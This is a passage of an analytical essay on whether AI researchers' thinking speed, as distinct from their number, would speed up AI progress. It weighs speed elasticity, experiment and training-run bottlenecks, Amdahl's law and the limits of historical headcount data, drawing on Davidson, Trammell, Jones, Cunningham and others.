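- 30 times the speed: 30^0.5 = 5.5 times the rate of progress

Together they make progress about 15 times as fast. The speed elasticity, σ (sigma), is the percentage rise in the rate of progress from a 1 percent rise in thinking speed, with everything else fixed. In this example it is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for headcount.

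The company in the example has 900 times as much thinking per day as before. Under the same model, progress would be 7.7 times as fast if the company ran 900 copies of each researcher at human speed, and 30 times as fast if it ran one copy of each at 900 times human speed. A forecaster who knew only the total amount of thinking could be wrong by a factor of about four, even if every exponent in the model were correct.

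The exponents are also guesses. Davidson and Houlden say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence about λ. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that the paper didn't justify its value for λ, and worried that readers would mistake its formal presentation for evidence.

Davidson and Houlden also consider estimates from five AI researchers. Asked about the same combination of 30 copies at 30 times the speed, the researchers expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast. Their typical answer was 5, which corresponds to about 10 for software alone if software accounts for half of progress. When they estimated the sources of improvement separately, the software figure was 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the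 easiest improvements. With λ still at 0.6, a total of 8 would imply a speed elasticity of about 0.38, and the full range would imply 0.13 to 0.64.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also defines its future researchers by both speed and number. According to Davidson and Houlden, the group asked AI researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their computing power, and the researchers expected to progress 40 percent more slowly. With some further assumptions, the group calculated that 30 copies at 30 times the speed would make software progress 21 times as fast. This figure combines the effects of speed and number and doesn't give a separate value for speed.

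In the group's other estimates, the speed-up depends heavily on the AI's quality. The group expects a speed-up of 5 from a "superhuman coder" and 417 from a "superhuman AI researcher". Davidson and Houlden take the superhuman AI researcher to be as fast and numerous as the AIs in their own example, but as capable as the best human researcher instead of an average one.

### Can one number stand for every kind of researcher?

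Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises both Forethought papers and the AI Futures Project for measuring research in a single unit. In such models, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible.

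Davidson answers a similar objection without claiming that a crowd could do a genius's work. He starts from a small difference, such as a researcher one standard deviation more productive than the average, who might be worth three average researchers and make progress 1.5 times as fast. He then assumes that each further step of the same size also multiplies progress by 1.5. At the level of a genius, the equivalent number of researchers becomes absurdly large, but that number is only a calculating device, and the result depends on the assumption that the multiplier stays the same. He concedes that he is combining two unrealistic assumptions and hoping that they roughly cancel.

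The same defence can apply to speed. Ten doublings would make a researcher about a thousand times as fast, which is equivalent to some 100,000 ordinary colleagues if λ is 0.6. It doesn't matter that no laboratory could use so many people, provided that the tenth doubling of speed helps as much as the first. Davidson can at least use differences among humans to estimate the value of the first step in quality, but there are no such differences in speed to examine. The later doublings are also the most likely to leave researchers waiting for their experiments.

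Tadepalli's alternative splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research each chip produces on those tasks. With chips and human staff fixed, progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough, because the slower one eventually holds back the other. This requires the returns to each to exceed 1. The estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and progress accelerates in 49 percent of simulations.

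Tadepalli compares efficiency to population growth among automated researchers, so a faster AI counts as more of the same labour. The model then raises total research output to the power λ, which applies the penalty for duplicated work to speed as well as headcount. If λ is 0.6 and everything else in the laboratory speeds up equally, a tenfold speed-up makes progress only about four times as fast in this model, when it ought to be ten times as fast. Even without assuming that quantity can replace quality, a model can still treat ten months of thought by one researcher as equivalent to one month by each of ten researchers.

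### The research effort aggregator

Cunningham and colleagues explicitly state the assumption behind all these conversions. They combine human researchers, the chips that run AI researchers and the chips that run experiments into one quantity, which they call an "R&D effort aggregator", and assume that only this total affects how quickly algorithms improve. They explain that this assumption lets them use historical data on human inputs to predict the effect of AI inputs. If a given amount of human effort used to double algorithmic efficiency, the same amount of effort from AI must also double it.

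They measure the total's growth by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. They reason that a company trying to get the most research for its money would keep moving money to whichever input added more per extra dollar, until all inputs added the same amount. Spending shares then show how much each input contributes at the margin, or at least how much the company believes it does.

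AI labour enters the total as C^γ × K, where C is the AI's capability, K is the computing power used to run it and γ (gamma) is how much capability counts relative to quantity. The formula has no separate term for speed. Ten copies of an AI at normal speed and one copy at ten times the speed use roughly the same computing power, so they count as roughly the same amount of labour.

This would be a serious gap if Cunningham and colleagues needed the formula, but they also offer a route that doesn't use it. They doubt that anyone knows how humans, AIs and experiments combine to produce progress, since that depends on how the two kinds of researcher differ. For their forecast, they need to know only how much research effort rises when AI becomes a little more capable, which a company could measure directly. If a new model makes its research 20 percent more productive, the company can record that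 gain without knowing whether the model thinks faster, runs in more copies or has better ideas. Ideally, they suggest, a randomised trial would compare researchers with and without the more capable AI.

This argument is much better than one that relies on a particular exchange rate, because it doesn't require a value for λ or an estimate of how many students equal one Radford.

### Fifteen percent per point

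Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to see how large the effect must be. The index combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In past models, this score rose by about 4.5 points with each doubling of the computing power used for training. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise the score by as much as an equal increase in computing power does.

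Suppose algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, so the next model scores about 0.065 points higher. Since the authors take r to be 1, research effort has to rise by at least 1 percent to keep algorithms improving at the same percentage rate. The 0.065-point gain therefore has to add at least 1 percent to research effort, or about 15 percent per point. Above that threshold, progress would accelerate without any more chips or people. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching between them had made its research 15 percent more productive.

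The observed productivity gain is about 9 percent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 along with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between the two releases, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to that rate. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

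The authors think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. It also describes only people's work, which is one of several inputs to research, so the effect on total research effort should be smaller still. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4 percent per point over 16 points. The code each Anthropic engineer merges per day has risen roughly eightfold since 2024, but even that would be 14 percent per point, and lines of code tend to overstate research gains.

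However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the reported gain had risen from two times to four times over the last four points, each of those points would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The authors expect the effect to be growing, and say the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The formula with γ gives another rough check. It calculates the effect of capability on research effort as γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3 on this scale. If γ is 0.3, the share would have to be about half to reach the threshold, and if γ is 0.15, even the whole budget would fall just short. Almost no public data exist on this share.

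Two of the authors described the calibration as "very loose" and "meant to be a first draft" in a note for METR, the non-profit AI evaluator where they work. They called the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the model. The comparison between 15 and 9 percent is best read as showing that the quantity can be estimated, though this first estimate could easily be wrong.

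### When the mix changes

The Lucas critique also applies to a carefully measured total, because the total reflects the mix of speed, number and quality that AI researchers had at the time. Suppose a company has doubled its AI labour several times by running more copies, and each doubling made progress 23 percent faster, as Davidson and Houlden's exponents imply. If it then installs chips that run the same copies at twice the speed, progress should become 41 percent faster by the same exponents, so a forecast based on the earlier doublings would be too low. The forecast could instead be too high if the company's experiments can't keep up with faster thinkers.

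Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that the effect will stay constant. They argue that perhaps the most important empirical task in the field is to estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop, track it over time and project when it might cross the threshold. If AI researchers gradually became faster, repeated measurements would show the consequences, however many extra researchers a given speedup turned out to be worth.

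That works as long as the mix changes slowly compared with the measurements, and it may not. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company could also choose to speed up its AI researchers, perhaps within days, by running fewer copies faster on the chips it already has. It could not predict the effect from last quarter's total. Tracking is good for finding out whether progress is accelerating, but a company deciding whether to speed up its AI researchers needs to know σ itself.

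The paper's list of data wanted from AI companies includes an inexpensive survey of research managers. The survey would cover how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both, but not with the same researchers working at twice the speed. That question would be easy to add, though managers who have only ever employed humans would have to imagine the answer.

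## The view that experiments and coordination set the pace

A week-long experiment takes a week however fast the researchers think. Some economists and AI researchers therefore expect extra thinking speed to help a laboratory up to a point and then do very little, because the rest of the work doesn't speed up with it. The outside pace, e, is the speed, relative to today, of everything in research that isn't thought, such as chips, training runs and laboratory equipment. In Yudkowsky's equation, a whole civilisation ran on faster chips, so e rose along with thinking speed, but e stays at 1 in a company that speeds up only its AI researchers.

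### One cycle of AI research

Suppose a researcher suspects that a small change to a language model's design would make it cheaper to train. She works out why it might help and how to test it, then writes the code. The test trains several small models, some with the change and some without, and may occupy the chips for hours or weeks. She studies the results and usually starts again with a better idea. After many cycles, the company puts the changes that worked into a full training run, which produces a new model.

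| Step | What takes the time | What faster thinking does |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and design | Reading, reasoning, planning | Shortens it in proportion |
| Code | Writing and debugging, with short test runs | Shortens most of it |
| Experiment | Chips training small models | Nothing directly |
| Analysis | Interpreting results, deciding what to try next | Shortens it in proportion |
| Full training run | Chips training the new model | Nothing directly |

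If a cycle now takes a week of thinking and a week of computing, researchers who think ten times as fast would finish it in 7.7 days, and researchers who think a thousand times as fast would still need seven. The speed elasticity, σ, falls as researchers get faster, because waiting takes up a growing share of each cycle.

In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the five AI researchers whose estimates Davidson and Houlden used made a similar distinction. They assumed that computing power would keep growing as usual, and expected the 30 fast copies of each employee to speed up the design, coding and analysis of experiments. Most named the running time of experiments as the main limit on progress, and one said that experiments were already waiting for chips. They expected larger gains on small experiments, where writing the code usually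 takes longer than running it.

### Why a training run takes months

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In each step of training, the chips pass a batch of text through the model, calculate how each parameter should change to improve the model's predictions, and update all the parameters at once. The updates must happen in order, because each is calculated from the parameters that the previous one produced. If a run makes a million updates in 90 days, each takes about eight seconds, and the run can finish sooner only if the updates become quicker or fewer.

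Splitting each batch across more chips can make each update faster. But the chips have to combine their results before the next update can begin, and adding chips doesn't speed up this exchange. Each batch also has to pass through the model's layers in order. Beyond some number, the chips spend most of their time waiting for each other.

The company can instead use the extra chips to process bigger batches. A bigger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how the parameters should change, so the model needs fewer updates. Past a certain size, though, more text adds little to the estimate. OpenAI researchers proposed a useful approximation in 2018:

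updates needed = minimum × (1 + B*/B)

B is the batch size, and B* is a critical size that differs between tasks. At the critical size, a run needs twice the minimum number of updates. With ten times the chips and a batch ten times as large, it needs 1.1 times the minimum, so it takes 45 percent less time. Adding more chips could at most halve the time a run takes at the critical size.

A company also couldn't avoid the sequence by using more chips to try every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, even if each parameter were a single bit. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

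Actual runs tell us little about how short a run could be, because companies have been choosing to make them longer. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated from 38 leading language models that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A longer run gets more training out of the same chips. The drawback is that the company commits itself to the methods and chips available when the run begins. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the value of a run of length L that must end on a given date is proportional to

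L × e^(−gL)

The e in this formula is the mathematical constant 2.72, not the outside pace. The value is highest when L equals 1/g. Epoch AI's central figures are yearly improvements of threefold in algorithms and 1.35-fold in what a dollar of hardware can do. Together they make g about 1.4 per year, so the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months. Epoch AI expected companies to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 2025 to 2029.

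Chan and colleagues, who rely on the same analysis, write that training runs can take three months or more. They consider training the most significant slow process in AI research, but they found no direct evidence of how much such processes slow progress.

A minimum length for training runs would at least rule out forecasts in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. In Yudkowsky's calculation, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines "generation time" as the time taken by one trip around the feedback loop, from an AI system to the improvement it helps to produce. Ord proves that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. If every generation takes at least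 some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite improvement.

Growth could still be very fast. If no doubling could take less than three months, Yudkowsky's sequence would run 18, 9, 4.5, 3, 3 months and so on. The first ten doublings would take 52.5 months instead of just under 36, and progress would then continue at four doublings a year, six times the original rate. Each generation could also improve by more than the last. If each system built a successor that exceeded it by an amount proportional to the square of its own capability, progress would overtake any exponential even if every generation took the same time.

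### How many researchers a field can use

AI researchers may also get in each other's way. Trammell models this problem together with the slowness of experiments. The engineers in his robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, but an accurate enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once instead of one after another. He calls such tools and methods "parallelization technology". He also gives the example of Anthropic's work on agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

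In the standard equation, enough researchers can make progress as fast as anyone likes, even if λ is low. Trammell thinks this is implausible, and argues that research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. A simple way to express this is to let P be the number of researchers that a field's current tools allow it to use at once, and to replace N with the smaller of the two:

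dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × min(N, P)^λ

Trammell believes that P has usually grown fast enough that the shortage of researchers was the tighter limit. If so, historical records show what happens when N changes but almost nothing about what happens when P runs out.

After full automation, the outcome depends on how fast P grows. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- P keeps up with the AI workforce. The ceiling never matters, and the conclusions of the standard model hold.
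- P grows more slowly than the workforce, but faster than research gets harder. Progress still accelerates, though less sharply.
- P grows only fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

Suppose the useful workforce, P, rises by p percent whenever the technology improves by 1 percent. Once P is the tighter limit, the equation above makes the growth rate proportional to A^(pλ−β), so progress accelerates only if p is greater than β/λ, or 1/r. With an r of 1.2, the useful workforce would have to grow by more than 0.83 percent for each 1 percent improvement. If r is below 1, progress can't accelerate on fixed chips however good the tools are, because a field can't use more researchers than it has. An r above 1 is no longer enough to predict acceleration, because that also depends on p, which almost nobody has tried to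 measure.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on the consequences of rapid AI progress, gives a milder version of the idea and credits it to Trammell. A growing workforce would first divide up the tasks that are easiest to share, leaving work that is harder and harder to share. λ would then fall gradually as the workforce grew, instead of progress hitting a fixed ceiling. This would fit Greenblatt's two reactions to a λ of 0.4, which together implied a higher λ in small teams.

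A limit on headcount makes thinking speed more valuable. Suppose a company's chips could run 100,000 AI researchers at human speed, but its tools let it use only 1,000 of them. The other 99,000 would add nothing. If the company could instead run 1,000 researchers at 100 times human speed, all of that thinking could be useful. Trammell lists several ways automation could help research besides adding researchers, such as making each one more intelligent, but he doesn't include faster thinking.

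How much speed would help depends on why P is low. Trammell gives two reasons, with opposite implications. First, experiments have serial depth. More chips can run more experiments in parallel, but only technological advances such as faster chips can shorten each one, so faster thinkers would have to wait for experiments just as a larger team would. Second, researchers have to coordinate. They must avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and fit the pieces together. This is mostly thinking and communicating, so a team whose members all did both ten times as fast could coordinate about ten times as fast.

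One of the researchers Forethought interviewed worried that AI workers might slow a project down by creating work for each other, such as code to review. This is much less of a problem when everyone works 30 times as fast than when there are 30 copies of everyone.

AI researchers could also be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records of experiments without years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in P, which would reduce the advantage of speed over numbers. But today's copies also have the same blind spots, and one very fast copy would have them too. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

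### How much of research is waiting

The five interviewed researchers gave very different estimates of what 30 copies at 30 times the speed would achieve. Converted into multiples of the normal pace, their answers were:

| Researcher | A project they had worked on | Three to five years of AI progress | Ten years or more of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | no estimate |
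| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | no estimate | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 | 5 to 10 |

If the speed-up came only from faster thinking, the first researcher's answer would mean that thinking took up about a third of the project's time, and the fourth's that it took up more than nine-tenths. Their projects may have differed that much. The researchers may also have disagreed about how many experiments the AI copies could avoid.

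The researchers also disagreed about whether the benefit would last. The fourth expected progress to be ten times as fast over three years' worth of advances but only about three times as fast over ten years' worth, perhaps because the copies would use up the improvements that need little computing power. The first and fifth expected the benefit to grow.

These interviews are weak evidence. Forethought found the five researchers through professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research, and the interviewers didn't ask separately about thinking speed and the number of researchers. Still, all five expected some gain from 900 times as much thinking, though none expected progress to accelerate anywhere near 900-fold.

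In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones behind the standard equation) gives a more general way to estimate how much waiting slows progress. He treats research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, some by people and some by machines, and asks how much faster progress becomes when machines get better at some of the tasks and the laboratory divides its budget as well as it can.

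The answer depends on how gains on separate tasks combine into overall progress. If overall progress were the ordinary average across tasks, huge gains on one task could make up for a lack of progress on the others. Jones thinks something closer to a harmonic mean is realistic in many fields, which gives much more weight to the slowest tasks. With two equally important tasks, the harmonic mean can at most double, however much one of them improves.

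In his main example, machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive, but progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast. Removing a third of the delay makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can then move a third of its budget to the remaining tasks, which speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks, and the rest need equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, infinitely productive AI makes progress just 1.44 times as fast.

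The gains are much larger if AI also takes over human tasks. If infinitely capable machines did a quarter of the research tasks that people do now, progress would be up to 4 times as fast, and if they did 90 percent, it would be up to 225 times as fast. Jones applies this to a scenario by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in which millions of AI geniuses think at 10 to 100 times human speed. Jones calculates that progress would be less than ten times as fast if these AIs could do no more than half of the research tasks that people do today.

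In Davidson and Houlden's example, where thinking and experiments each account for half of software progress, thinking 30 times as fast makes progress 5.5 times as fast, and still faster thinking would increase it without limit. If thinking instead accounts for half of spending and Jones's harmonic mean applies, thinking 30 times as fast makes progress 2.9 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking makes it only 4 times as fast. Both models start with an equal split between thinking and experiments, but they differ in how well one can replace the other.

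The limit could be even lower than 4. Jones measures progress per dollar, and half of that gain comes from taking the money saved on thinking and spending it on more experiments. But that money can't shorten the chain of updates in a training run. If all the remaining work were serial like this, infinitely fast thinking would only make progress twice as fast.

Jones supports his choice of a harmonic mean with a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. It covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the harmonic mean was close to the estimate for the median field. But the study compared teams of people with different records and, like the estimates of λ, included no researchers who thought ten times as fast as the others. It measured how much a weak member holds back a team, which may be a poor guide to how much a slow experiment holds back a fast thinker.

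Another of Jones's arguments does involve an enormous change in speed. His computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, a task that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence that speeding up one mental task doesn't speed up a whole field to the same degree. AI researchers would also choose questions and interpret answers faster, so the comparison is weaker evidence about them. Jones himself expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, because they are almost entirely thinking, but far smaller gains in drug development and particle physics. AI research is partly software design, but its experiments can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

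### Ways around the wait

Fast researchers could use the waiting time to think. At 30 times human speed, a one-day experiment lasts a subjective month, and a three-month training run lasts more than seven subjective years. The interviewees suggested that AI researchers could watch every experiment constantly, stop the unpromising ones early and catch subtle mistakes, including running experiments that answer the wrong question. Their estimates of how much faster experimental work would go without any such mistakes ranged from a 5 percent speedup to a fivefold one.

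They disagreed just as much about whether more time would help researchers choose better experiments. One thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so researchers with more time could pick more of the valuable ones. Another replied that many people already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. If so, a subjective month of planning may be little better than a subjective week.

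Researchers could also run smaller experiments. AI companies already test most ideas on small models first, and the interviewees expected faster coding to allow many more of these tests. But some methods work only at large scale. For example, one interviewee said that training a model on human ratings of its answers works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2. Estimates of the gain from using smaller experiments wherever possible ranged from 5 percent to tenfold.

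Much depends on whether small experiments remain informative as AI models grow. Citing Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Chan and colleagues write that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this by themselves, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and full runs by the same factor. But Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and might learn to do it better. They regard the question as open.

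Another option is to keep improving a model after its main training run. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model for particular kinds of work, uses only a small fraction of a company's computing power. One interviewee said a lack of talent limits it more than a lack of chips, so it would suit fast AI researchers. They could also improve a model's scaffolding, the software that gives it instructions and tools. Ord estimates that the feedback loop for scaffolding can take seconds, compared with months for a better main training run and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines.

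Ord doubts that the fastest loops would get very far on their own. An AI system that repeatedly redesigned its own scaffolding might make some progress, but he expects the improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stayed the same. Faster thinking would bring those improvements sooner, but the researchers would then have to wait for a new model again.

Better algorithms could shorten that wait. If a new method needs half as much computation to reach the same capability, the same chips can finish in half the time. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the computation, at a cost of roughly half a million dollars. A company that used such a gain only to save time could cut a three-month run to about two days.

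Companies have mostly put their gains into better models rather than shorter training runs. Epoch AI's figures imply that each year algorithms became about three times as efficient and runs became 1.4 times as long. But faster progress would give companies a reason to shorten their runs. The longest worthwhile run is 1/g, which would fall from 8.6 months to about one if algorithms improved ten times as fast as they do now. Today's run lengths therefore partly reflect today's pace of research, and forecasters shouldn't treat them as a fixed delay.

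Progress elsewhere, such as better chips, might also loosen the limits on AI research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors that help each other, in an economy whose growing output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. But Ord's result still implies that growth can't become infinite if improving chips or training models always takes some minimum time, though it could be explosive for a while.

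Recent results from OpenAI show that progress can speed up greatly even when training runs take months. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well 13 of the company's models predicted text from its own codebase after pretraining, the main stage of training. From 2022 to early 2026, the models' error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Larger runs, better algorithms and AI research labour could all have contributed, so the effect of faster thinking can't be isolated from these figures. But they show that the yearly improvement from pretraining had not reached its limit before February 2026, even though pretraining is the step that faster thinking does least to shorten directly.

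## What records of headcount can and cannot reveal about speed

The writers who expect a great deal from faster researchers and the writers who expect little are looking at the same history. They disagree about how progress depends on the number of researchers (N), how fast they think (s) and how fast everything else in research runs (e). A wider version of the standard equation has room for all three:

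dA/dt = A^(1−β) × F(N, s, e)

F is whatever rule turns the three quantities into progress. In the standard equation, F is θ × N^λ. Human research provides evidence about F only at s = 1.

### Different formulas, same history

The formulas in this table are illustrations, not estimates. They leave out the constant θ, and each reduces to N^λ when s and e are both 1. The last two columns show how many times faster progress becomes if only thinking speeds up.

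| Assumption | F | Pace at s = 10 | Pace at s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research is all waiting | e × N^λ | 1 | 1 |
| Projects are 60% thinking and 40% waiting, in turn | N^λ / (0.6/s + 0.4/e) | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Speed and outside pace matter equally, and each can make up for the other | s^0.5 × e^0.5 × N^λ | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Research is all thought | s × N^λ | 10 | 50 |

If the outside pace never changed, even a century of perfect data on human researchers would fit all four formulas equally well. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data would look the same whatever the value of the quantity they want to know. Better records would make the estimates of λ and β more precise but would not help us choose between the formulas.

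More headcount data would therefore not help. A forecaster who thought the last formula was twice as likely as the first before studying such a record should still think it exactly twice as likely afterwards. Any confidence people have about the value of speed can't have come from headcounts.

Even the effect of headcount is only partly identified. For the American economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β as 3.1 if λ is 1 and 2.4 if λ is 0.75. Both pairs of values give almost the same r.

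Ho and Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that forecasters also apply the standard equation far outside the conditions it was written for. It was meant to describe economies in which the number of researchers and productivity grew by a few percent a year, but research input in an automated laboratory could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. They think experiments are now the best way forward and suggest, for example, giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets, though none of their examples varies thinking speed.

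Economists have found a way around a similar problem. When firms use more machines per worker, it is hard to tell whether machines replace workers easily or new technology has changed how useful machines and workers are. Economists had generally thought that the two effects could not be estimated together. Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, used simulated data to find conditions under which they can be, by modelling firms' choices as well as their output. If a firm keeps hiring after wages rise, economists can infer something about what its workers are worth to it. Historical records don't allow a similar inference about speed, because no laboratory could buy faster human thought.

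### Speeding up the clock

A laboratory in which everything ran twice as fast would make the same discoveries in half the calendar time, so doubling both s and e must double F, whatever the headcount. This follows from logic alone, and Greenblatt's formula already assumes it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about history as a whole.

It follows that if thinking and everything outside it each become 1 percent faster, progress becomes 1 percent faster. The speed elasticity, σ, is the share of that gain that comes from faster thinking. The elasticity to the outside pace is the rest, so the two sum to 1. Neither faster thinking nor faster equipment should slow research down, so σ must lie between 0, for a field that is all waiting, and 1, for a field that is all thought. In a project where researchers alternate between thinking and waiting, σ equals the share of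 time they spend thinking.

This gives some reason to doubt models that treat speed as more headcount. If λ is 0.6, such a model raises speed to the power 0.6. The clock argument then requires an exponent of 0.4 on the outside pace, as if waiting accounted for 40 percent of the work, even though nothing connects λ to the amount of waiting.

The clock argument also makes old laboratories informative. Suppose a field's equipment once ran at a hundredth of today's pace. Speeding up that entire laboratory a hundredfold would give it equipment as fast as today's and researchers who think 100 times as fast as today's. If the old laboratory made progress at a tenth of today's pace, the sped-up one would progress at ten times today's pace, which implies an average σ of 0.5 over that range of thinking speeds. If the old laboratory made progress at half of today's pace, the sped-up one would progress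 at 50 times today's pace, and the average σ would be about 0.85.

Ordinary thinkers with slow tools are therefore something like fast thinkers, and records of research do contain them. The former Intel engineer who answered Yudkowsky gave evidence of this kind. If chip design cycles shorten almost in proportion to computing power, the outside pace accounts for nearly all of the elasticity, and σ is close to 0 for that part of the work.

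The comparison works only if the two laboratories have equal headcounts, equally hard problems, and equipment that differs only in speed. Historical cases rarely come close to meeting these conditions. Researchers with slow computers chose experiments that those computers could finish, and much of the later growth in computing power came from using more chips rather than faster ones.

Data on the number of chips can still give an upper limit for σ. A chip that runs twice as fast can do the work of two, so faster chips should help at least as much as the same proportion of extra chips. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending, and infer that 1 percent more computing power adds about 0.67 percent to research input. With a λ of 0.6, that would speed up progress by 0.4 percent, so the elasticity to the outside pace would be at least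 0.4 and σ at most 0.6. With a λ of 1, σ would be at most 0.33. Both limits depend on the company having divided its budget well, and on a spending share that Ho and Whitfill could only narrow to between 0.59 and 0.75.

### Why a small test would mislead

Even if a laboratory measured σ by making its researchers slightly faster and changing nothing else, it would learn only the effect of a slight speed-up. A forecast for a 50-fold speed-up based on that measurement might still be far off.

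Take a project that is 60 percent thinking and 40 percent waiting. Duraisamy writes Amdahl's law as

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

where f is the share of the work that becomes faster and S is how many times faster it becomes. Here f is 0.6 and S is the thinking speed, s. At first σ is 0.6, but it falls quickly:

| Thinking speed | Pace of the project | σ at that speed | Pace if σ had stayed at 0.6 |
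|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.23 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 10.5 |

For researchers who are 10 percent faster, Amdahl's law predicts 5.8 percent more progress and a constant σ predicts 5.9 percent, a difference that no realistic trial could detect. But at 50 times human speed, the two predictions differ by a factor of more than four.

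Duraisamy calls the calculation simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks stay in the same proportions. Researchers with time to spare might redesign a project to need less waiting, which would raise the limit of 2.5. But they would have to keep cutting the waiting as they got faster, and a trial at nearly human speed wouldn't show whether they could.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the same decline inside AI models. If an AI model depends on two processes that each add to the total compute it uses, and AI researchers can improve only one of them, each further improvement matters less, and the elasticity falls towards zero. They expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. They also don't assume that the exponents in the standard equation are constant.

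How quickly σ falls depends on how well thinking can make up for slow experiments. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) examines this with a formula in which a number called ρ (rho) measures how easily one input replaces another. Applied to speed, with thinking and everything outside it mattering equally at the start, it becomes

F = N^λ × (0.5 × s^ρ + 0.5 × e^ρ)^(1/ρ)

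This is Amdahl's law at a ρ of −1 and becomes the third formula in the first table as ρ approaches 0, and σ starts at 0.5 either way. Doubling thinking speed makes progress 1.33 times as fast at a ρ of −1, 1.40 times at −0.2 and 1.41 times as ρ approaches 0. Unlimited thinking speed makes progress twice as fast at −1 and about 30 times as fast at −0.2, and there is practically no limit near 0. A forecaster who knows the starting value of σ exactly can therefore still know almost nothing about the effect of very fast researchers.

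A commenter on Davidson's post thought history could at least give a value for ρ. The commenter estimated that the computing power available for AI experiments had varied by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and the labour devoted to frontier AI research by only three or four. If neither could replace the other, the scarcer one should have become a hard limit long ago, and adding more of the plentiful one would have been pointless. Yet AI companies still spend heavily on both. Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple formula and took it as a reason to put ρ above −0.2.

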